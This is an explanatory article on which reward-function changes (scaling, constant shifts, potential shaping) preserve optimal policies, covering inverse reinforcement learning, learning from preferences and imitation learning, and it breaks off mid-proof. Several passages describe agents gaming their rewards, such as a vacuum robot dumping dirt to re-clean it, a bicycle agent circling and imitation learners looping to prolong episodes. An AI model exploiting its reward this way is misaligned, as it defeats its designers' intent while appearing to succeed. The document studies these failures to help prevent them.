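# Which differences between reward functions change optimal behaviour: positive scaling, constant shifts and potential shaping

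## Rewards, optimal policies and the problem of inferring a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function sets how much each step is worth. Usually a designer writes this function and the agent looks for good behaviour under it. The reverse problem is to infer a reward function that would account for behaviour, or for people's judgements about behaviour.

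The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour has many answers, because reward functions with quite different values can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. Changing a reward function in only a few places can also change which behaviour is optimal. Anyone inferring a reward therefore needs to know which differences between reward functions matter, and for what purpose.

### A world with two rooms

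The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step from state s, by action a, to next state s'. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

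For example, a robot works in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. At each step it chooses which room to be in next, and it always gets there. It earns 2 for staying in the kitchen, where the work is, and −1 for walking from the hall to the kitchen, which uses battery. It earns 0 for staying in the hall or walking back to it. We call this reward function the kitchen reward. The discount factor γ is ½, and the robot is equally likely to start in either room.

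The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of events. The first reward has weight 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on. If the robot starts in the hall, walks to the kitchen and stays there, its rewards are −1, 2, 2, 2, …, and with γ = ½ its return is −1 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1.

A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from following that policy starting in state s. Under the policy "always kitchen", the hall has value 1, as computed above, and the kitchen has value 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4.

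The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. Staying in the hall for one step and then going to the kitchen has a Q-value of 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Staying in the hall for one step has an advantage of ½ − 1 = −½, and leaving the kitchen for one step has an advantage of −3½.

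No action has a positive advantage under "always kitchen", which means that no departure from it, however brief, would help. It is an optimal policy: no other policy has a higher expected return. Every MDP of this kind has at least one. The robot has three other policies that involve no randomness, and averaged over the coin toss the expected returns are:

- always kitchen, 2.5
- never move, 2
- always hall, 0
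- always move, −1

The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return, including the randomised ones that this list leaves out.

The coin toss matters because if the robot always started in the kitchen, "never move" would earn as much as "always kitchen", since the robot would never enter the hall under either policy. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a stricter definition that avoids the tie by requiring an optimal policy to take a best action in every state, even in states it never visits. When the robot may start in either room, the two definitions give the same optimal policy.

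The optimal policy also depends on the discount factor γ. Walking to the kitchen gives the robot a reward of −1 now and 2 at every later step. If γ is below one third, the later rewards are discounted so heavily that the robot does better to stay in the hall. A reward function therefore determines which policies are optimal only in combination with the rest of the MDP.

### Why anyone infers a reward

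The reward for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rewards for most tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. In a textbook case, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Driving is hard because a driver cares about several things at once and can't easily state the rate at which one trades off against another, as Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

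Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as people's driving. The idea goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its first formal treatment. The problem is to find the reward function of an MDP, given the rest of the MDP and a policy that is optimal in it.

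Copying the demonstrated behaviour is sometimes enough, but a copied policy is little help in situations that the demonstrations never covered, whereas an agent with a reward function can work out what to do there. Economists were inferring preferences for this reason well before machine learning researchers did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour could not show directly what a cut would do, so the economists estimated what car owners want and then computed how the same people would act under other rates. The survey also covers what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of IRL, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's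 recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Demonstrations have an obvious limit, which is that somebody has to be able to give them. Nobody can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues therefore learned from comparisons. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The researchers modelled the chance that the person prefers clip 1 as

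exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the current estimate gives to the two clips. They adjusted the estimate until these chances fitted the recorded answers, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on that estimate and so produced new clips to judge. (They also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.) About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip.

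Developers now train language models in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides the method into three parts: collecting human preferences between responses, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model while keeping it close to its initial version.

### Why the answer is not unique

Behaviour and preferences show only what a reward function implies. If two reward functions imply the same behaviour, no amount of data on behaviour can distinguish them, and the same is true of preferences.

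If the reward is zero for every step, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward is consistent with anything the robot might do. This is the simplest case of what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Their algorithms use a heuristic to select a reward function from this set, favouring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward but does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one.

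The table compares the kitchen reward with two others in the same flat, again with γ = ½. The bonus reward differs from the kitchen reward in one entry, giving 1 instead of −1 for walking to the kitchen. The doorway reward gives 1 for entering the kitchen, −4 for leaving it, and 0 otherwise.

| | Kitchen reward | Bonus reward | Doorway reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for one step** | | | |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
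| Hall to kitchen | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| **Expected return of a policy** | | | |
| Always kitchen | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Never move | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always hall | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Always move | −1 | 1 | −3 |

"Always kitchen" is the only optimal policy in each of the three columns, so someone who watches a perfectly rational robot settle in the kitchen cannot tell which of the three reward functions it has.

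Comparing two reward functions entry by entry can be misleading about whether they rank policies the same way. The doorway reward has almost no entries in common with the kitchen reward, yet every policy's expected return is exactly 2 lower, so the ranking and all the gaps are unchanged. The bonus reward is nearly identical to the kitchen reward but reverses the order of the last two policies. An even smaller change can alter the optimal policy. If the penalty for walking to the kitchen rose from 1.9 to 2.1, the robot in the hall should stay where it is instead of going.

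Counting free numbers gives a rough idea of why this happens. A policy for the two rooms has two, the probability of staying in each, while the reward function has four. Rawat and Rust make the same count in general and find that a policy has one fewer free number per state than a reward function that depends on state and action. So even an analyst who knows the agent's exact action probabilities cannot fully determine the reward function without adding an assumption. Economists often assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still be false.

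Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. In the formula of Christiano and colleagues, the predicted answer depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. The team noted that the data did not determine the overall level of the learned rewards, so it rescaled them to an average of zero and a fixed spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, states more generally that comparisons can identify only those features of a reward model that affect differences in reward. *UBP2* (2026), on learning efficiently from preferences, so makes no claim to recover the true reward and studies a proxy that would produce the same preferences.

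### The same for which use?

Someone who only wants the robot to behave well in this flat can use any of the three reward functions, because the robot goes to the kitchen under all of them. An inferred reward should be judged by whether it agrees with the true one on whatever will be computed from it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether data about a reward function are sufficient for a given use. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce given unlimited observation, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from R. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every pair of reward functions, so that rewards producing the same data always give the same result. Whether two reward functions count as equivalent therefore depends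 on g.

The most common g is an optimal policy. If f and g are both the set of optimal policies in the flat, the test is passed trivially.

The policy ordering is a more demanding g. The same data don't determine it, because the kitchen and bonus rewards have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues argue that this ranking matters because practical learning algorithms often miss the best policy, and what the user ends up with then depends on the order of the rest. Suppose training has produced only "always hall" and "always move", and the kitchen reward is the true one. A user who chooses by the bonus reward takes "always move" and gets 1 unit less true return than "always hall" would give.

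The third use is to predict an agent that makes mistakes. Many IRL methods assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q is the Q-function of an optimal policy, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. An optimal robot in the hall acts the same way under the kitchen, doorway and bonus rewards. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 stays put there 38 per cent of the time under the kitchen and doorway rewards but 18 per cent under the bonus reward, where staying put loses more return.

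A closely related policy, the soft-optimal policy, maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse motivates it with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, where one missed connection would lose more time than the faster route saves. Economists derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that people act on shifting tastes that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent under standard assumptions about those tastes.

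How closely an inferred reward should match the demonstrator's depends on why it is being inferred. Skalse notes that for imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are really the demonstrator's, as long as they help with the copying. It matters a great deal if the purpose is to find out what a person wants.

Three kinds of change to a reward function recur in this work. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A constant shift adds the same number to the reward of every step. Both are positive linear transformations, which are familiar from utility theory. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) added potential shaping, which also preserves optimal policies. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s'. The doorway reward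 is the kitchen reward shaped with a potential of 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

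## Positive scaling and constant shifts, and why episode length matters

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal behaviour. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it either, if all episodes have the same length or all go on forever. Many reinforcement learning tasks don't meet this condition.

### Two short proofs

Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the rewards along one course of events, and write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π.

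Suppose that R' = λR for some number λ. The new return is

λr₀ + γλr₁ + γ²λr₂ + … = λ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

which is λ times the old one. This holds for every course of events, so it also holds on average, and J'(π) = λJ(π) for every policy. If λ is positive, whichever of two policies had the higher expected return still has it. Positive scaling therefore preserves the whole policy ordering, including the optimal policies at the top. Doubling the kitchen reward changes the expected returns of the robot's four policies from 2.5, 2, 0 and −1 to 5, 4, 0 and −2.

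If λ = 0, every reward is zero and every policy is optimal. A negative λ reverses the policy ordering. If the kitchen reward is multiplied by −1, the robot's optimal policy is to walk back and forth forever, which was previously its worst. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) draws the same contrast for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. Such an agent would not change its behaviour if every reward r became ar + b with a > 0, but it generally would if r became −r.

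Now suppose that R' = R + c. If the task never ends, the return grows by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

and it grows by this amount whatever the agent does. So J'(π) = J(π) + c/(1 − γ) for every policy. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, the sum stops early and comes to c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), or simply cT when there is no discounting. Either way all policies gain the same amount and the ordering stays put. Adding 3 to every entry of the kitchen reward, with γ = ½, adds 6 to each of the four returns and makes them 8.5, 8, 6 and 5. The gaps between policies are what they were before, whereas scaling multiplies the gaps by λ.

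An endless task needs a discount factor below 1 for this to work. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that without discounting a constant shift would make the value function diverge. (They also show that the shift is a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.)

### The connection with utility theory

The same two freedoms, a positive factor and an added constant, appear in the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to the summary in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.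 The axioms require, among other things, that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one it prefers.

The theorem also settles how much freedom there is in choosing the utility function u. Take a worst outcome W and a best outcome B. For any outcome x in between, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. Since u has to represent this indifference,

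u(x) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W).

The agent's preferences fix p, so we can choose only u(B) and u(W), with u(B) the larger, and these two values determine every other utility. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are therefore related by a positive affine transformation, u' = au + b with a > 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero and their unit.

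In an MDP, the outcome is a whole course of events, and its utility is the return. Multiplying every reward by λ multiplies every return by λ. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, as long as every course of events goes on forever. The theorem applies to the utility of complete outcomes, so a change to individual rewards has to be judged by its effect on the return. Applying a rule that looks affine or keeps the rewards in the same order is not enough to guarantee the same optimal behaviour.

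Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh extend the theorem to sequential decisions, and their result explains where rewards come from. They show that if an agent's preferences are memoryless, meaning that how it ranks possible futures doesn't depend on the step it has just taken, then its utility must be a reward for that step plus a positive factor times the utility of what follows. The uniqueness argument makes this plausible. The utilities before and after the step rank the same futures in the same way, so one must be a positive affine function of the other. The added constant is the reward, and the factor acts as a discount, though it may differ from one step to another.

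### Keeping the order of rewards is not enough

Changing the rewards can alter the best choice even if larger rewards stay larger. Two small examples show this for squaring, which keeps rewards in the same order when none is negative.

An agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a coin toss that gives 0 or 9. The coin toss gives 4.5 on average, so the certain reward is better. If the rewards are squared, the certain reward becomes 25 and the coin toss gives 0 or 81, which is 40.5 on average, so the agent should now choose the coin toss.

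The same reversal can happen without chance when rewards accumulate over time. Without discounting, 3 followed by 3 gives a return of 6, which is better than the return of 5 from 5 followed by 0. Squaring each reward changes the returns to 9 + 9 = 18 and 25 + 0 = 25, so the second sequence becomes better. In both examples, squaring stretches the gaps between large rewards more than the gaps between small ones, and comparing sums or averages depends on the size of these gaps as well as the order of the rewards.

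Other functions cause the same problem as squaring. In a task that lasts one step, the reward is the utility, so the uniqueness argument applies directly, and any change to the rewards that isn't positive affine will change the ranking of some pair of lotteries. A small exception is rewards that take only two values, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A straight line passes through any two points, so every order-preserving change to such a reward is affine.

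Recent work in robotics shows how easy it is to confuse positive affine changes with changes that only preserve the ordering of rewards. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict rewards for manipulation tasks from camera images and a written description of the goal. They cite Ng and colleagues to show that positive affine changes preserve optimal policies, and infer that the ordering of rewards matters more than their absolute scale. They therefore trained the model on pairs of observations, labelled only by which had the higher reward.

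That inference goes too far, because a model could order every pair correctly and still return the square of the true reward. But when Krack and colleagues trained policies, they kept a plain success signal as the reward and used the model's score as the potential in potential shaping, which preserves optimal behaviour whatever values the potential takes. They add that this guarantee doesn't strictly cover their case, because a camera image shows only part of the state.

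### When episodes can end at different times

Many tasks stop when something happens: a game is won, a robot falls over, a car reaches its destination. The agent's own behaviour then decides how many rewards it collects. If an episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, adding c to every step adds cT to the return, and T differs from policy to policy. In expectation,

J'(π) = J(π) + c × (expected length of an episode under π).

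Suppose each step in a maze has a reward of −1, the goal is three steps away, and the episode ends at the goal or after ten steps. Going straight to the goal has a return of −3, and wandering until the limit has a return of −10. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes these returns to 3 and 10, so wandering becomes optimal. With a shift c below 1, the reward for each step stays negative and going straight to the goal remains optimal. At c = 1, every policy has a return of zero.

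Adding a constant c to every reward makes the worse of two policies the better one when c times the extra length of its episodes exceeds the original gap in return. A negative c favours policies that finish early. If a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and the episode ends when it falls, lowering every reward by 2 makes it best to fall over at once.

The problem remains with discounting, because the shift then adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which grows with T, though more slowly. The table shows the returns in the maze with and without discounting.

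| Reward in the maze | Goal after 3 steps | Wandering for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, γ = 1 | −3 | −10 |
| 2 added to each step, γ = 1 | 3 | 10 |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −2.71 | −6.51 |
| 2 added to each step, γ = 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 |
| 2 added to each step and after the end, γ = 0.9 | 17.29 | 13.49 |

An episode that stops is equivalent to one that moves into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every further reward is zero. With this state included, every trajectory lasts forever, so the proof for constant shifts applies again. But adding 2 only to the steps before the episode ends isn't a constant shift of this larger reward function, because the absorbing state's reward stays at zero. If the absorbing state gets the extra 2 as well, as in the last row, every policy gains 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and going to the goal is optimal again.

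Instead of simulating an endless absorbing state, a programmer can add the shifted rewards that would follow the end of the episode to the reward for the last step. Their discounted total at that step is cγ/(1 − γ), which is 18 in the maze. Without discounting, the total would be infinite, so the remedy is to make every episode the same length. In the maze, the agent then receives the extra 2 for all ten steps even if it reaches the goal after three, and the returns are 17 and 10.

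Positive scaling needs no such care. It multiplies the zero rewards after the end too, and they stay zero.

Constant shifts are harmless only with a fixed horizon or some other control on episode length, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel. In standard route-choice models, for example, trips end at the destination and rewards aren't discounted, so the rewards must rule out infinitely attractive loops. If a shift gave a drive round the block a positive total reward, each extra lap would add more, and no route would be optimal.

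The most drastic form of the exception appears in theoretical work on agents that can die. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a simpler related agent that knows its true environment from the start. In their setting, the probabilities of the agent's possible next perceptions may sum to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent perceives nothing more, and prove that for such an agent, dying is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with reward zero.

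The range of the rewards therefore determines whether the informed agent avoids or seeks death. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any life with some reward in it is worth more than zero, so the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the rewards negative. Any life is then worth less than zero, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues call this change very unusual, because behaviour normally doesn't depend on such transformations.

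Their result is compatible with the claim in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that an agent with perfect knowledge ignores a shift. The difference is whether the environment can stop. When the probabilities always sum to 1, it never stops, so there is always a next reward to shift and the usual invariance holds.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains an agent to behave like an expert. Episode length caused problems there because some popular methods made the learned reward always positive or always negative, though nobody intended the sign to describe the task.

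The best known of these methods is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner is then trained by reinforcement learning on a reward that rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rank individual steps in the same order, but staying in the episode earns the learner reward under the first formula and penalties under the second.

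*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified the problem and gave a small example. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. With an optimal discriminator, the positive formula gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and 0 for going back, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the learner has no reason to stop looping, even though the discriminator correctly identifies going back as the one wrong step.

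Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much the reward's sign could achieve alone. They froze an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every step, so the positive formula produced the same reward everywhere and contained no information from the expert. They used this reward to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The robot reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. In episodes of fixed length, a constant reward would have made all policies equally good, so the robot could not have learned anything from it.

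The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and with the positive reward it completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. The team fixed this by treating the absorbing state like any other state. They added a marker to the learner's observations that shows whether the episode is over, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. With this change, the arm quickly learned from demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. They also tried adding the reward from after the episode's end as a lump sum, using the formula for the maze, but training was much less stable.

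Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and worked out when survival bias takes over. Suppose that a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other, and that the expert needs p steps to finish. A learner can copy the first p − 1 steps and then dither, alternating a wrong action with a right one and never finishing. The expert's last step adds γ^(p−1)R to the return. Dithering adds

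γ^p R + γ^(p+2) R + … = γ^p R/(1 − γ²),

which is more as soon as γ > 1 − γ², that is, when γ is above about 0.618. Practical discount factors are close to 1.

They proposed a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. In the idealised case it gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. Dithering then adds −γ^(p−1)R/(1 + γ), which is negative for every discount factor, so finishing is always better. This idealised reward is the earlier one doubled and then lowered by R at every step. If all episodes had the same length, the change couldn't affect the best policy. Here the policy affects episode length, so the shift can remove the incentive to dither, for the same reason that a shift caused the problem in the maze.

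The team tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. In two of them, an episode could end early only at the goal. In the other three, it could also end early in other ways, such as when the agent touched lava or opened the wrong door. The demonstrations were 1,000 episodes from a trained expert. The table shows the percentage of 60 episodes, taken from three training runs, in which the trained agents completed the task. The "Negative, untrained" column gives results for a discriminator fixed at 0.5, and "Learned ending" is the team's own version of the method of Kostrikov and colleagues.

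| Task | Positive | Negative | Negative, untrained | Learned ending | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key, then reach the goal | 0 | 100 | 25 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door; any of four doors ends the episode | 0 | 93 | 38 | 26 | 97 |
| Open the red door, then the blue; the blue one ends the episode | 0 | 83 | 0 | 70 | 91 |
| Reach the goal; lava also ends the episode | 0 | 85 | 65 | 76 | 97 |

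Agents trained on the positive reward almost never completed a task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. With the negative reward, agents needed no demonstrations in the simplest task, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early and avoid further negative reward. The negative reward became less reliable when there were more ways to end the episode. In the four-door task, it led to shorter episodes than the neutral reward, but more of them ended at a wrong door.

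The evidence for the neutral reward is weaker than the table makes it look. Three training runs are too few to distinguish 97 per cent from 93. Jena and colleagues also rewrote the method of Kostrikov and colleagues to learn only from fresh experience, whereas the original reuses old experience, so the table doesn't test the published algorithm. Still, their explanation for the method's lower scores is reasonable. The method has one absorbing state for all endings, so it can't use the reward after an episode ends to tell lava from the goal.

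The neutral formula allows rewards of both signs but doesn't guarantee the right sign throughout training. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined it, as used in another imitation method, and found that it could make agents quit early in tasks where they have to survive. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps, so nearly all rewards are negative and the learner is better off ending the episode. The proof by Jena and colleagues assumes that the learner can already collect positive rewards by copying the expert, and all five of their tasks reward finishing.

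*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a diagnostic test of this problem. The agent moves between two states for up to ten steps, and from one of them it can also enter a terminal state, which ends the episode. In the task EarlyTerm+, every reward is 1, so the agent should avoid the terminal state. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should enter the terminal state as soon as it can. The two reward functions differ only by a constant shift of 2.

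The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times on each task, for 500,000 steps, with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two of the three GAIL implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. So the outcome depended on the implementation, even though all three nominally ran the same algorithm. An implementation of learning from human comparisons gave results anywhere between random and expert. It compared clips of equal length, which can't reveal a constant shift, so the learned reward kept the random values it started with.

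These findings changed how researchers test such methods. The documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, warns that in some standard tasks with variable episode length, an algorithm needs to learn only a single bit, the sign of the reward. One such task is balancing a pole on a cart, where the episode ends when the pole falls. A method with a built-in preference for the right sign will score well on this task even if it has learned nothing from the expert.

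According to the documentation, correcting the bias doesn't fully solve this, because the rule for ending the episode still reveals information about the task. The correction only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally. The library therefore raises an error by default when someone tries to train GAIL or several related methods on variable-length episodes. Christiano and colleagues had also removed variable-length episodes in their work on human comparisons, so that the agent could learn what it ought to do only from human feedback.

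### Constant rewards in current training

Engineers also use this effect deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on training robots to move by learning from human motion, adds a positive constant at every time step, called a survival reward. Its stated purposes are to discourage the robot from ending the episode early and to keep the total reward positive. If every episode had the same fixed length, this term would not change which policy is best.

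A constant shift can reduce performance when nobody accounts for episode length. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a Hopper agent for a million steps on its true reward, then subtracted 1 from every reward and continued for another 250,000 to a million steps. The average true return over five runs fell by 30 to 42 per cent, from 3,193 to between 1,862 and 2,250, while training showed no sign of breaking down.

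Zhang and colleagues present the shift as an example of a persistent error in the training signal and don't discuss episode length. Episode length is the obvious possible explanation, though the arithmetic is less simple than in the maze. Hopper's episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the trained robot was earning about 3.2 per step before the shift and could still earn about 2.2 after it. Falling over still meant losing future reward, but about a third less than before, which could make a faster and riskier gait worthwhile. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compares the agents with their own earlier performance and not with agents that trained for equally long on the true reward. Some of the loss may come from the learning algorithm, which had to adjust to a sudden fall in rewards.

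Ending episodes early can change behaviour even when the reward stays the same. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robots that learn from a human expert's emergency stops. The method starts from an existing policy and adds a reward meant to reduce the number of stops, while keeping the robot's behaviour close to what it was before. In one test, the researchers set the added reward to zero throughout but let each stop end the episode. The robot still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at the task collapsed. When it was stopped, it lost all the reward it could have collected afterwards, and this loss outweighed everything else. The researchers fixed this by ending the recording at the stop but still counting the estimated value of the next state.

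For a language model, an episode is one response, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it ends when the model produces an end marker. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, describes this as a difficulty that classic reinforcement learning doesn't have, since the episode's length results from the policy and also affects how training goes. Because the length can vary, the effect of adding a constant to the reward depends on where it is added. Without discounting, adding 1 to the score of each finished response doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, while adding 1 for each token rewards the model for writing longer responses.

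Developers also use this effect in the other direction, by penalising length. Among the methods in the review, LCPO combines a reward for correct answers with a penalty based on a target length given in the prompt. LEASH raises its penalty when responses exceed the target and lowers it when they are shorter. DAPO applies no penalty up to a threshold, then a penalty that grows as the response gets longer.

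## Potential shaping: the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the task. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that only potential shaping is safe in every environment.

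### Extra rewards that mislead a learner

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

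*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) lists similar cases. A football-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Some newer agents get a bonus for going where they can't predict what will happen next, and one of these got stuck in front of a screen that flashed random images.

In this example, a path of four squares leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the first square to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step along the path.

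| Reward | One step forward | One step back | Back and forward again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 added for progress | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 added for progress, 3 subtracted for retreat | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With only the bonus for progress, the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, so it can collect unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal. Adding a penalty of 3 for each step back brings the total for each detour back to its original value of −2.

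The repaired bonus is potential shaping. The four squares have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. The added reward for each step is the change in potential, so the added rewards cancel whenever the agent returns to where it was. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this as the intuition for the undiscounted case, in which the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle.

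### Why potential shaping preserves optimal policies

With discounting, the reward added to a step from s to s' is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The factor γ is needed because the agent receives the −Φ(s') of the following step one step later, when it counts for less. Over the first T steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, so the sum collapses. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, so for every policy

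J'(π) = J(π) − (expected potential of the starting state).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount and the policy ordering is unchanged. For the doorway reward, the potential is 4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The average starting potential is 2, and each policy's expected return fell by that amount.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy with physics precise. The work needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the heights at the start and end, not on the path between them. Similarly, the total that potential shaping adds over a trajectory depends only on the trajectory's first and last states and its length.

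The proof that Ng and colleagues used looks at one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the Q-function of an optimal policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')],

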